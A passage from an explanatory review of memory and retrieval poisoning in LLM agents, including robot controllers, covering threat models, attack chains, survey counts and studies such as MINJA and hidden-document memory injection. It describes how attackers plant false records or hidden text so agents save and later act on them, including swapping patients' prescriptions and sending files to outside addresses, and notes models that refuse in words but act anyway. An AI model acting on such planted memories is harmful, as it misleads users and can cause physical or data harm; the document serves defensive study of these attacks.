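# Poisoned memory and retrieval in LLM agents that control physical systems

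## How stored text can lead an agent to an unsafe physical plan

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses actions, calls tools and reads the results over many steps. Engineers now connect these agents to robots, vehicles and household devices, so a request in ordinary language can lead to physical motion. At each step the model works from its context, which is all the text and other input it reads to produce its next output. Some of the context comes from the user and some from sensors. The rest comes from storage, as notes the agent saved in earlier sessions and documents a search program fetched for the current task.

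Context poisoning means planting false or hostile content where an agent will later read it as context. In a chatbot, this usually leads to a misleading answer. An agent that controls a device can reason correctly from a planted statement and still produce a physically unsafe plan, meaning a sequence of actions that could injure people or damage property if the device executed it. Several steps lie between the text and actuation (turning a command into motion or another physical effect, such as heating or unlocking), and any of them can fail.

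### From a request to a moving motor

*Agentic Robotics*, a survey by Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), describes three kinds of work involved in putting a cup into a closed cabinet. Deciding to open the cabinet first is task planning, finding a path for the arm is motion planning, and regulating grip force is control. In an LLM agent, the language model does the task planning, and conventional robot software or separately trained policies usually do the rest.

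*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a position paper from the Grid Robotics group, describes the parts in more detail. A program called the harness surrounds the model. It includes a context manager that assembles the model's input, a tool interface that lists the tools and robot skills the model may call, and a planner that keeps and revises the list of subtasks. It also contains the memory and a verifier that uses evidence to judge whether a step worked. The skills themselves, such as grasping or navigating, are in the layer below the harness, and a low-level controller below them moves the motors. A frontier model may take from several seconds to tens of seconds to make one decision, while the controller typically repeats its loop between 50 and 1,000 times a second. The model therefore does not steer the motors from moment to moment, even in designs where it sends target positions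 straight to the controller.

Other systems divide the work similarly. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a report on Google's robot models, describes an orchestrator that plans and may consult digital tools, and an action model that turns the orchestrator's instructions into low-level robot actions. In *ADM-Planner* (2026), a planner for mobile robots with arms, the language model can only choose from skills such as navigate, approach, grasp and deliver, and fill in their arguments. A separate executor rechecks the next action against the latest memory before calling the controller, which handles the trajectory, collision avoidance and grip.

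This division limits what planted text can do. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* places hard force and speed limits, protective stops and permissions below the model. In a robot with such limits, a false sentence in the context cannot by itself make an arm exceed them, but it can still send the arm to the wrong place. A robot can also roll slowly into a room where it should not be while staying within every force and speed limit. Rechecking the next action against memory catches a plan that has drifted from the record, but it does not catch a plan that follows a false record, because the two agree.

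### Persistent memory

A model can read only a limited amount of input at once. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites an estimate that a context of 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) holds roughly three minutes of dense memory from a robot's several sensors. Developers therefore give agents persistent memory, which is information that an agent saves in one session and loads or searches in later ones. For example, the robot agent in *From Language to Action* (2026) saves episodic memories, or records of earlier tasks, to simplify later planning. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, divides the life of a memory into formation, evolution and retrieval, and notes that an agent need not perform all three at every step.

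Coding agents don't control physical systems, but their documentation specifies who writes an agent's memory and when the agent loads it. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the manual page for the coding agent Claude Code, describes two sets of files. The user writes instructions and rules, and the model writes notes on what it has learned, choosing what to keep. The program loads both sets at the start of every conversation, but only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the model's notes. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a page for developers who build their own agents, describes a looser arrangement in which the model looks through a directory of memory files before starting a task and opens the relevant ones.

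The manual page adds that the model treats these files as context and that nothing enforces them. To block an action regardless of what the model decides, a developer has to use a mechanism outside the model. Likewise, a planted note can affect the device only by influencing the model that reads it.

How far a planted note can reach depends partly on when its file is loaded. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents whose memory files contained hostile text, and they distinguish files that the program loads automatically from files that the agent chooses to open. A note in an automatically loaded file enters the context in every session, while a note in another file enters only when the task leads the agent to open it.

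### Retrieval-augmented generation

Large collections need a search. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the standard method: before the model answers, a program searches a retrieval store, which is a body of documents or records, and copies the best matches into the context. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), the paper that gave the method its name, uses two encoders, neural networks that turn a piece of text into a list of numbers called an embedding. One encoder, $E_D$, processes the documents in advance. The other, $E_Q$, processes the query when it arrives. The score of a document $d$ for a query $q$ is the inner product of the two embeddings:

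$$s(q,d) = E_Q(q)^{\top} E_D(d)$$

The system then takes the $k$ documents in the store $D$ with the highest scores:

$$\mathrm{Top}_k(q) = \underset{S \subseteq D,\; |S| = k}{\arg\max} \; \sum_{d \in S} s(q,d)$$

Many systems use cosine similarity, which divides the inner product by the lengths of the two vectors; *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives both measures. The formula does not measure a text's truth, age or authorship. In an invented example, four notes score 0.82, 0.79, 0.74 and 0.61 for a query about the study in a house, and $k$ is 3. Only the first three notes enter the context. If the third is false and the fourth corrects it, the model reads the false note without the correction.

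Developers can combine similarity search with other criteria. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes systems that filter entries by recency, task or type, then search by similarity, and then rerank the results before adding them to the prompt. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) describes a kind of agent that runs two searches over past tasks, one ranking them by shared words and the other by embeddings. The agent reads everything that either search returns, so an item needs to rank high in only one of them.

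Retrieval also misses relevant records. In *Memorix*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) ran existing memory systems on groups of related coding tasks. The best system returned 79% of the shared memory in the first recall of every related task, and two others returned 63% and 58%. These misses are a defect for the user, but they are also one reason a planted record may stay in a store through many sessions without reaching the model.

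### Routes into the context

A false premise is an untrue statement that the agent treats as fact. It can be about the world, the user or past events, and it can reach the agent through prompt injection, a saved memory or a poisoned retrieval store.

Prompt injection is input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when it comes through the user's channel, and indirect when it arrives in other material the model reads. Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, apply this distinction to robots in a simulated kitchen. In the direct case, they alter the task instruction. In the indirect case, they assume that someone has left text in the room, such as a printed notice on a counter, and that the robot's perception system adds this text to its observations.

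The idea of indirect injection goes back to *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023), which argued that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions because the model receives both as text. The paper sorts attacks by how the text is delivered. In passive injection, the attacker leaves the text where the system will later retrieve it, such as on a web page or in a code repository. In active injection, the attacker sends the text to the system, for example in an email that an assistant program processes automatically. How forcefully the text is worded doesn't affect the category, so a message to a household assistant's inbox would count as active and a false line in an online appliance manual as passive. The paper also lists cases in which a user is tricked into pasting the text, and cases in which the attacker hides it, for instance inside an image.

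Memory poisoning is context poisoning in which the content is saved to persistent memory. An attacker may write to the memory file directly, a user may copy someone else's configuration without checking it closely, or the agent may save the content itself after reading it in a document. Greshake and colleagues gave an early demonstration of the last case, using a GPT-4 chat program with a simple store for notes. An injection led the model to save part of the injected text. After a reset, the program behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory, and then the injected behaviour, a pirate accent, returned.

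Gadgil and colleagues compare the difference to a familiar one in web security, between hostile code that a website reflects back once and hostile code that it stores and serves to later visitors. Their results on current coding agents qualify the older demonstration. They found it difficult to make an agent overwrite its own memory files by showing it untrusted content, but hostile text already in those files could affect both the current session and later ones. The security organisation OWASP lists memory and context poisoning as a separate risk for agents, and its *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) identifies the core problem as agents carrying untrusted input forward.

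In retrieval-store poisoning, the attacker places content in the documents or records that a RAG system searches. The agent doesn't need to have written or read that content before, and one store may serve many agents. This category overlaps with memory poisoning when an agent searches its own past tasks by similarity, as in *MemoryGraft*, because the agent's memory is then also a retrieval store.

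The three routes can overlap because "memory" and "retrieval store" describe where text is stored, while "prompt injection" describes what the text does to the model. A saved memory that contains an attacker's instruction is a delayed indirect injection, but one that contains only a wrong fact is not an injection. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, has entries for these routes.

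In training-data poisoning, the attacker instead tampers with the data a model learns from. This changes the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, so inspecting notes or documents will not reveal it. Deleting a false note removes the premise if no copy exists elsewhere, but changed weights stay until somebody retrains or replaces the model, and they affect every customer who uses it. Greshake and colleagues point out that prompt injection needs less technical skill and money than backdoor attacks on models, and almost no control over the model. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) leaves training-data poisoning out of its analysis of a robot with a cloud-hosted planner because robot operators often rent a model over the network and have no hand in its training.

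### An instruction and a false premise

Suppose a household robot keeps notes about the rooms it cleans. One note lists the study as empty on weekday afternoons, but somebody now works there at those times. One weekday afternoon, the user asks the robot to run its noisy floor polisher wherever nobody is. The agent searches its notes, finds the study listed as empty and plans to begin there. Its reasoning is sound at every step, but the outdated note leads it to disturb the person in the study.

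A planted instruction in the same notes might tell the robot to polish the study whatever the user asks for. This instruction competes with the user's request, so a well-trained model may ignore it, and a filter that looks for commands in data could detect it. The false note contains no command, and the robot uses it to carry out the user's request, so the only sure way to find the error is to look in the study. The same inference becomes dangerous when the robot controls a machine heavier than a floor polisher.

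Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence, from programming and without any attacker, of how much models rely on wrong information they are given. They gave coding agents documentation for the right version of a software library, for wrong versions only, or none at all. On tasks with Torch, a machine-learning library, the agents passed 75.6% with the right documents, 71.1% with none and 37.8% with the wrong ones. With Matplotlib, a plotting library, the figures were 65.9%, 58.7% and 52.7%. Wrong documents were worse than none for both libraries, though by much less for Matplotlib. A robot with a camera might do better, since it can sometimes check a note against what it sees, but the software results don't measure that.

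Saved text can also influence a model without stating anything a filter would flag. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran paired online discussions between LLM agents. The two versions were identical except that the first agent to reply was hostile in one and constructive in the other. Summaries of the hostile discussions scored below the usual threshold of a toxicity detector, but agents that read them wrote more toxic replies than agents that read the matching neutral summaries. A hostile tone is different from a false fact about a room, but here too the saved text influenced the output without containing an explicit instruction.

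A robot's memory can also be wrong without an attack. Hu and colleagues note that a record of where a cup was seen does not establish where it is now. One system in their survey sometimes classified failed actions as successful. This kind of error can add false entries to the robot's record of the world. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* recommends recording when and how each stored item was observed and keeping every item open to revision. Without those details, an outdated entry may look the same as a planted one.

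### The stages and their probabilities

The path from planted text to physical effect has five stages. The table lists a probability for each, all invented for illustration.

| Stage | What has to happen | Invented probability, given the stages before |
|---|---|---|
| Write | The false text enters persistent memory or the retrieval store | 0.95 |
| Retrieval | The text enters the context in a later session | 0.5 |
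| Uptake in reasoning | The model treats the statement as true and uses it | 0.7 |
| Plan | The resulting plan is physically unsafe | 0.2 |
| Execution | The device carries out the unsafe part of the plan | 0.5 |

With the initials $W$, $R$, $U$, $P$ and $E$ for the stages, the chance that the text leads to a physical effect in one later session is a product of conditional probabilities:

$$\Pr(\text{effect}) = \Pr(W)\,\Pr(R \mid W)\,\Pr(U \mid W,R)\,\Pr(P \mid W,R,U)\,\Pr(E \mid W,R,U,P)$$

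Each factor is conditional on the earlier stages, so the product is valid even if the stages are not independent. With the invented figures, the product is 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.5, or about 3.3%.

Studies usually report an attack success rate, the share of trials that met the attacker's stated aim, but the aim differs from study to study. For example, three research groups could test the same hypothetical robot and report very different rates. The first puts the note in the store, counts how often the search returns it, and reports 50%. The second pastes the note straight into the context, counts unsafe plans, and reports 14% (0.7 × 0.2). The third measures the whole chain and reports 3.3%. All three figures are correct, but a reader who didn't check which stages each group measured would conclude that the robots were very different. Some experiments measure the later stages separately.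 Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, for example, count the harmful actions that the model attempted and those that the simulator executed, so the difference is the number of attempts that failed at execution.

Agents can also produce unsafe plans when no text has been planted. *Physical Agentic AI* (2026), which covers how LLMs coordinate robot teams, reports that a model with a strict list of the robots' capabilities may still dispatch skills that nobody requested or that are physically invalid. Researchers therefore need a comparison run without the planted text before they can attribute an unsafe plan to poisoning.

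Persistence changes the arithmetic. The write happens once, and the other four stages get a fresh chance in every later session. Given a successful write, the chance of an effect in any one session is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.035. Over twenty sessions, if they are independent, the chance of at least one effect is

$$0.95 \times \left(1 - (1 - 0.035)^{20}\right) \approx 0.48$$

or about 48%. However many sessions follow, the figure cannot pass 95%, the chance that the write succeeded in the first place.

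Real sessions are unlikely to be independent. A search over an unchanged store returns the same items for the same query, so a robot with a fixed routine may retrieve the note every time or never. If the retrieval figure of 0.5 means that half of all robots always retrieve the note and the other half never do, the risk over twenty sessions for a robot picked at random falls from 48% to about 36%. In the extreme case where every stage turns out the same way in every session, the risk over twenty sessions is 3.3%, the same as for one.

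The note may also disappear. Gadgil and colleagues checked whether planted text was still in the memory files after a series of sessions, and found that this varied substantially between systems and models. If the note had a one-in-ten chance of being deleted at the end of each of the invented robot's sessions, the twenty-session figure would drop to about 24%.

Other mechanisms increase the risk. The agents that Srivastava and He describe save each task they judge successful to memory, along with a record of how they did it. If a task relied on the false note and seemed to go well, the agent can save a second record containing the same error, and later searches could retrieve either one. The probability of retrieval in such an agent grows from session to session, so 48% could be too low.

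## What threat models and surveys of LLM-controlled robots predict

Researchers can look for a path from planted text to motion before they attack anything. They can build a threat model by working out from a system's design how an attacker could misuse it. Nagaraja and colleagues did this for a robot with a cloud-hosted planner in *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*, and they believe theirs is the first work to trace network, perception and language attacks from input to motion together in a single model. Researchers can also survey published attacks to see which parts of a robot they reach. Four surveys from 2026 do this, but their coverage of stored memory varies widely.

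### The modelled robot and its missing checks

The robot in the threat model drives on the ground and takes commands over a wireless link from an edge server, a nearby computer that does the heavier processing. Nagaraja and colleagues drew the system as a data-flow diagram, which shows the programs, the data stores, the outside parties and the flows between them. The edge server runs five programs:

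- The user interface accepts tasks.
- The sensor program turns camera video and robot data into a description of the scene.
- The prompt builder combines the task, the scene description, retrieved state and the safety rules into one input.
- The interaction manager sends that input to a language model in the cloud and receives a plan.
- The orchestrator matches the plan to the robot's skills and sends the commands.

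The server also holds three stores: a session memory that keeps task context and intermediate results from one planning cycle to the next, a store of the robot's skills and tools, and a store of system prompts and safety rules.

The edge server and the robot each have their own trust boundary. Data that crosses a boundary comes from, or goes to, something the system's owner cannot assume is safe. The team examined six crossings with STRIDE, a standard checklist of spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action when no record can disprove it), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Which threats apply depends on the type of element, since a data flow can suffer only tampering, disclosure or denial of service, while a program can suffer all six. On the wireless link, for example, an attacker might alter a command, listen to it or jam it, and might also impersonate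 the robot. The team took the specific threats from three public catalogues, which cover conventional computer attacks, attacks on machine learning and attacks through language. All three kinds can occur at a single crossing, as they do on the wireless link.

| Crossing | What passes | Check that the modelled system lacks |
|---|---|---|
| User and edge server | Tasks in, status messages out | The interface checks syntax but cannot tell a hostile instruction from an ordinary task |
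| Edge server and cloud model | Assembled input out, plans and tool calls back | The interaction manager may forward a well-formed but unsafe plan without validating it |
| External camera and edge server | Video in | The camera does not authenticate its frames or sign their timestamps |
| External resource service | Data for the edge server or the cloud model | The edge server cannot see what the service sends to the cloud model |
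| Edge server and robot | Commands out, status and sensor data back | The orchestrator does not check speeds and waypoints against safe limits, or skills against the mission |
| Robot and surroundings | Motion out, observations in | The system has no authenticated, timestamped sensor records |

No component keeps tamper-evident logs, so after an accident an investigator could not establish whether the operator, the model, a sensor or someone on the network caused the robot's motion.

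These gaps are in a design on paper, and the team did not check how many real robots have them. A robot with the force and speed limits that *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* recommends would have at least part of the fifth check.

### Three chains from input to motion

Nagaraja and colleagues then traced three chains through the diagram. The first starts when an operator types a hostile instruction. The instruction passes from the user interface through the orchestrator to the prompt builder, which adds session memory, safety rules and the scene description. The interaction manager sends everything to the cloud model, and the plan comes back through the orchestrator to the robot. The attack works only if the instruction enters the system, the model turns it into an unsafe plan, and no later check catches the plan. Since no program between the user and the robot judges whether a plan is safe,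 safety depends on the model's own training.

In the second chain, someone places text or a misleading image in view of the external camera. The sensor program converts the camera image into a scene description and adds it to the prompt, where the model may treat part of it as an instruction. A manipulated image that would make a conventional vision system misclassify an object can change the whole plan in this setup.

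The third chain is the closest to retrieval-store poisoning. While planning, the cloud model consults an outside knowledge base and receives a poisoned entry, such as a false notice that a safety rule no longer applies in one area. The model uses the entry in its plan, which returns to the edge server and then goes to the robot. The edge server has no record that the model consulted an outside source.

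Some of the chains have stronger published evidence behind them than others. For the first, the team cites attacks that produced harmful actions on robots, and for the second, attacks that used images to control the output of models that read both images and text. The third relies on the indirect injections of Greshake and colleagues, who did not test robots, so its last steps are an extrapolation. The chains show that text can reach the motors of this design when the listed checks are missing, but nobody ran them, so their success rate is unknown. The team names trials on a physical robot as future work.

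All three chains end in motion within the same planning cycle. The threat model covers poisoned memory in one closing paragraph, which notes that hostile content from any chain could enter the session memory or the stored prompts and rules. The prompt builder might then retrieve it in later cycles without the attacker needing access again. The team does not trace this as a fourth chain, possibly in part because its analysis starts with data that crosses a trust boundary, while the session memory sits inside the edge server with the programs that use it. A full chain would have to specify what the system saves, whether each entry includes its source, and when it expires.

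### The embodiment gap

A filter for harmful language is not enough to keep a robot safe, as Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*. They use the term "embodiment gap" for the disconnect between a language model's abstract reasoning and the robot's physical situation. An order to move forward is safe in an open space but disastrous near a cliff or a person, and a filter that checks only the words cannot tell the two cases apart. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, also warn that an instruction without any harmful language can lead to hazardous motion. They want systems to check plans against physical constraints as well as meaning.

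Huang and colleagues point out that a harmful plan has to consist of valid commands that the particular robot can execute. Attacks developed for chatbots often fail on robots because the plans they produce contain logical errors or call functions that do not exist. Some models also refuse a request in words but carry out the action anyway. Counting refusals or harmful sentences can therefore overstate or understate the physical risk.

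False facts, like the note about the empty study, also pass such filters. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* that rejecting malicious prompts does not protect a robot that relies on a forged record of an object's location.

### How much published work covers memory

Liu and colleagues collected 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences, up to 15 August 2026. They sort attacks by the first trust boundary the attacker compromises, regardless of technique or the final accident. This gives twelve attack surfaces in five layers.

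| Layer | Attack surface | Attack records | Defence records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development and supply chain | Models, training data and components | 16 | 12 |
| External information | User instructions | 15 | 8 |
| External information | **Context, memory and retrieval** | **2** | **2** |
| External information | Signs, labels and other meaningful objects in the scene | 10 | 5 |
| External information | Cameras and other sensors | 29 | 20 |
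| External information | World state and the robot's own position | 4 | 8 |
| Cognition and decision | Internal reasoning | 12 | 10 |
| Cognition and decision | Task planning and goals | 17 | 22 |
| Cognition and decision | Actions, code, tools and skills | 29 | 46 |
| Infrastructure and collaboration | Middleware, networks and outside services | 6 | 2 |
| Infrastructure and collaboration | Communication between robots | 4 | 4 |
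| Physical execution | Execution control and availability | 5 | 18 |

One record can count towards several surfaces, so the columns add up to more than 58 and 61. Context, memory and retrieval has the fewest attack records, about 3% of the total, while sensors and action interfaces each appear in half of them.

As Liu and colleagues describe them, neither of the two studies in this category had an agent save a false statement and recall it in a later session. One study poisoned worked examples in the prompt, and the other introduced hostile content into the context through more than one kind of input. The category includes worked examples, conversation history, tool results and cached plans, as well as persistent memory and retrieved documents.

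The sorting rule also puts memory that several robots share under communication between robots, and a forged map of occupied rooms under world state. Even if every record under those two headings concerned a stored falsehood, the total would be at most ten of 58.

Liu and colleagues call this coverage misaligned with where agent design is heading. More robots are acquiring persistent memory, where a falsehood can remain after the input that introduced it is gone, and automatic summaries and stored skills can carry the error forward in a new form. Of the 61 defence records, 46 cover the action interface. Defences there may not help much, because a monitor can check whether the next action is dangerous but may not detect the poisoned memory that keeps producing bad plans.

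The counts show how much academics study each attack surface and, according to the survey, should not be read as measures of risk. Papers on sensors and actions are numerous partly because the models involved are popular and partly because the attacks are relatively easy to score. A rarely studied surface could be safe, dangerous or awkward to test.

### Claims about robot memory and the tests behind them

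*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers with a section on agent memory, makes the most direct prediction. It states that persistent poisoning of an embodied agent's personalised memory can cause repeated unsafe physical behaviour. The only work cited in that sentence is SmartAgent, a personalised agent for the "cyber world", according to its paper's title. The citation shows that such agents exist, but the sentence gives no test of what happens when one is poisoned. The source for a second claim, that memory poisoning causes cascading failures among several agents, is a security company's online guide.

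Their table of attacks lists three memory-poisoning studies. Two targeted general LLM agents, and the third, AgentPoison, targeted agents that use retrieval, including one for driving. Liu and colleagues did not include AgentPoison in the two memory records they counted, so their count misses at least one relevant attack. They describe their collection as a snapshot.

Huang and colleagues group attacks on LLM-controlled robots into jailbreaking, backdoors and prompt injection, and do not treat memory as a separate target. Their search excluded work on purely digital systems, which would leave out memory attacks on general agents. They include memory among the defences, for instance as a running database of commands and outcomes that helps the planner notice contradictions. One framework with this kind of record raised task success by 30.8% under injection attacks, but it also included safety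 validation and structured prompt assembly, so the gain cannot be credited to memory alone. The figure also does not show how the planner would behave if the database contained false entries.

Feng and colleagues trace three illustrative attack chains, which begin with a spoofed sensor, compromised middleware, and contaminated training data or updates. None begins with stored memory. They mention memory modules and retrieval in a passage on backdoors, and recommend isolating memory and filtering what an agent retrieves. For poisoned knowledge, they cite BALD, the same backdoor study that Huang's and Liu's teams discuss, so the agreement among these three surveys rests partly on a single result.

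Tests with real consequences are scarce because, as Li and colleagues note, researchers cannot ethically or legally run systematic trials in which a robot might injure somebody. Simulators avoid this danger, but Feng and colleagues caution that their safety scores depend on assumptions such as calibrated sensors and fixed delays, and are not direct evidence about a deployed robot.

Liu and colleagues propose that experimenters at least report unsafe plans and physical outcomes separately. In each test, the experimenter counts the plans that meet the attacker's goal, $n_{\text{plan}}$, and the final physical states that meet it, $n_{\text{final}}$. Dividing each count by the number of tasks, $N$, gives a planning rate and an execution rate:

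$$r_{\text{plan}} = \frac{n_{\text{plan}}}{N} \qquad r_{\text{exec}} = \frac{n_{\text{final}}}{N}$$

In a hypothetical test of 200 tasks, the plan might meet the attacker's goal in 80 tasks (40%) and the final state in 20 (10%). The difference would show how often the robot's lower layers had stopped the attack.

Neither of the two rates measures how often the robot retrieves a poisoned memory. Suppose the invented robot retrieved the false note in 100 of the 200 tasks, and all 80 unsafe plans came from those. The planning rate would still be 40%, but the model would have produced an unsafe plan in 80% of the tasks in which it read the note. An experimenter who did not record retrieval could conclude that the model usually read the note and planned safely anyway, when the search had often failed to retrieve it.

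## Experiments in which the agent itself saves the false memory

Studies of digital agents have measured the write and retrieval stages more closely than studies of robots have. In the six laboratory studies below, the attacker sends the agent ordinary queries or leaves text in something it will read, and the agent saves the false memory itself. The attacker cannot edit the memory store. The tasks are mostly digital, such as looking up hospital records, shopping online, answering email and editing files. The studies show how a false statement enters memory and is later retrieved, but none of them traced its effect on a moving machine.

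### One user poisons another user's answers

In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested an attack called MINJA on agents whose users all share one memory. The attacker is a regular user who can send queries and read the replies but cannot edit the memory directly or alter anyone else's queries. For each new query, the agent retrieves three to five similar past queries from memory, along with the reasoning it used for each, and adds them to its context as worked examples. The attacker tries to get a misleading example into that memory.

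In the hospital version, the attacker picks two patients, A and B, and sends queries that lead the agent to reason that A's data are now filed under B's number. The agent saves this reasoning. When a doctor later asks for A's prescription, the agent's memory search may return the saved reasoning, and the agent may then fetch B's prescription. Fetching B's record follows logically from the false premise, but A could receive the wrong drug.

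The team tested three agents, all running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. EHRAgent answers questions about two databases of hospital records, MIMIC-III and eICU. RAP shops on a simulated website. The third agent, which the team built, answers multiple-choice exam questions. The attacker wanted EHRAgent to swap one patient for another in MIMIC-III and one drug for another in eICU, RAP to swap one product for another, and the third agent to give a wrong answer.

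An injection counted as successful if the agent produced the attacker's reasoning in reply to one of the attacker's own queries. An attack succeeded if that reasoning appeared again in the reply to a later query about the victim's term. On average, 98.2% of injections and 76.8% of attacks succeeded. The injection success rate hardly varied, but the attack success rate ranged from 57.0% on MIMIC-III to 98.9% for the shopping agent with GPT-4o.

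It took more than one false record to produce these figures. For each pair of terms, the attacker sent 15 queries, shuffled among 50 unrelated queries from other users. In the exam, the attacker sent 10, shuffled among 30. Performance on queries that did not mention the victim's term fell by less than two percentage points on average in the hospital and shopping tests, and by ten points in the exam. In most of the tests, an operator who watched only overall performance would have noticed little.

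When Dong and colleagues raised the number of harmless queries from 25 to 100, attack success fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on MIMIC-III, but only from 95.6% to 88.9% on eICU, and it barely changed in the shop. They suggest that MIMIC-III queries are short and similar across patients, so harmless records displace the poisoned ones in the search results.

### What correct records do to the attack

The harmless queries in those tests never mentioned the victim's term. But a hospital's memory would normally hold correct records about the patient the attacker picks. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested the attack with such records present in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*. They argued that the published success rates came from idealised conditions. They quote those rates from an earlier version as above 95% for injection and above 70% for attack success on most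 datasets.

The experiment used a health-records agent, one pair of patients and 50 variants of the attack, each with two attack queries. When the agent's memory started empty, the attack succeeded in 62% of trials on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. When the memory already held six legitimate records, two of them about the victim, the success rate fell to about 6% on GPT-4o-mini and to zero on Llama.

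The attack failed at different stages on the two models. On GPT-4o-mini, the injection rate also fell, from 100% to about 26%. Sunil and colleagues attribute this drop to the search, because the correct records resembled the new query more closely than the poisoned ones did. On Llama, injection stayed near 100%, so the poisoned records still got in, but the model followed the correct examples instead.

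When the agent retrieved ten records per query instead of three, attack success rose partway back, to 38% on GPT-4o-mini and 27% on Llama. Increasing the number of attack queries from two to four made no significant difference.

The re-test shows that a few correct records about the same patient can matter a great deal, but it doesn't give a general failure rate for MINJA. It covers only one pair of patients and two small models, its search compares queries letter by letter instead of by embeddings, and its attacker sent far fewer queries than the original attacker. The team expects the attack to be much harder in a hospital system with millions of records. That is plausible, but nobody tested a store that large, and it may still hold few records about any one patient.

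The same paper tests a defence that gives each candidate memory a trust score between 0 and 1 and stores only those with high scores. The attack set contained 101 poisoned queries, and the model that ran the agent also judged what it saved. With GPT-4o-mini, the defence rejected all 23 entries that reached it, including the harmless ones, which left the agent without any long-term memory. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 entries, and 54 of those were poisoned. Every accepted entry, poisoned or not, had a score of 1.0, so a second check of the scores at retrieval would have removed none of them.

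### A false memory about the user

MINJA needs a memory that many users share. A personal assistant usually keeps a separate memory for each user, so an outsider has to reach that memory through something the user asks the assistant to read. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested this route on six models that were current in early 2026.

In the first session, the user asks about a document, such as a news article, legal filing or piece of code, that contains text hidden by the attacker. The attack succeeds at this stage if the assistant saves a false memory about the user. In a later session, the document is gone, so the attack can affect what the assistant does only through the saved memory. The attacker sees neither the memory nor the later conversation.

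The team combined documents from 15 kinds of source with 700 invented memories. Of these, 500 were about the user's preferences, beliefs or circumstances, and 200 were meant to cause an action, such as sending files to an outside address. The table gives results for assistants that write their own memories. The last two columns cover only later tasks on a topic related to the memory.

| Model | Saved: memories about the user | Saved: memories aimed at an action | Acted on, once retrieved | Whole chain, action memories |
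|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% | 60% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% | 66% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% | not reported |

Before the assistant acted, a separate model chose which saved memories to pass to it. On related tasks, this model picked the poisoned action memory 94 to 98% of the time. On unrelated tasks it picked that memory only 13 to 18% of the time, and the assistant then acted on a retrieved memory in 6 to 17% of cases. So a memory about filing an expense report is unlikely to be retrieved while the assistant is booking a flight.

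An embedding search that returned a fixed number of results was much less selective, retrieving the poisoned action memory at least 98% of the time even on unrelated tasks. The team attributes this to the way action memories broadly resemble the requests people make of agents. For memories about the user, cutting the number of results from 15 to five reduced retrieval on unrelated topics from 34–44% to 3–6%.

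The range of 60 to 89% in the fourth column, the paper's best-known result, is the share of related tasks in which the agent performed or attempted the attacker's action once the memory was in its context. The abstract on the conference page for *Hidden in Memory* describes it as a share of successful injections, which would be lower because some saved memories are never retrieved.

Pulipaka and colleagues measured the later stages separately from the first, so that models which saved few memories would still have enough cases to study. They obtained most of the test memories by asking each model directly to save them. The last column comes from another analysis, which followed the memories that the attack itself had planted. There, GPT-5.5 saved 79.0% of the memories for related tasks, the selecting model retrieved 98.7% of those, and GPT-5.5 acted on 83.3% of the ones retrieved:

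$$0.790 \times 0.987 \times 0.833 \approx 0.65$$

For the same model and unrelated tasks, the whole chain succeeded in 2% of cases.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's low overall rate comes from the first stage. It often told the user that it had found a hidden request in the document and would not act on it. When the other models did not save the text, they mostly ignored it without comment. The surrounding program also affected how much was saved. GPT-5.5 saved nearly everything when the team presented documents and the memory tool in the style of OpenAI's products, but less when the team used Anthropic's or Google's style. The team had to reconstruct some of these set-ups from leaked prompts.

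Such differences may help explain why Gadgil and colleagues found it hard to make coding agents overwrite their memory files by showing them untrusted content. Saving a new fact about the user with a dedicated tool is more routine than rewriting a file of project instructions. Having a separate program do the saving also lowered most of the rates, including to 75.0% for GPT-5.5 and memories about the user. That program saw only the user's question and the assistant's answer, so it could save the false statement only if the answer contained it.

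The invented personal details most closely resemble the false note about the empty study. The models often treated a made-up health condition as a real constraint and changed their advice to fit, even though it contained no instruction. Such details influenced 40% of conversations, averaged over the six models and over both related and unrelated conversations.

### Four ways into memory and nine weaknesses

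Agents differ in what prompts them to save something, and this affects how an attacker can reach their memory. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish four write channels:

- **Direct instruction:** text in the context tells the agent to save something, and the agent saves it as given.
- **Standing rule:** the developer's instructions tell the agent to keep relevant information, and the model judges what qualifies.
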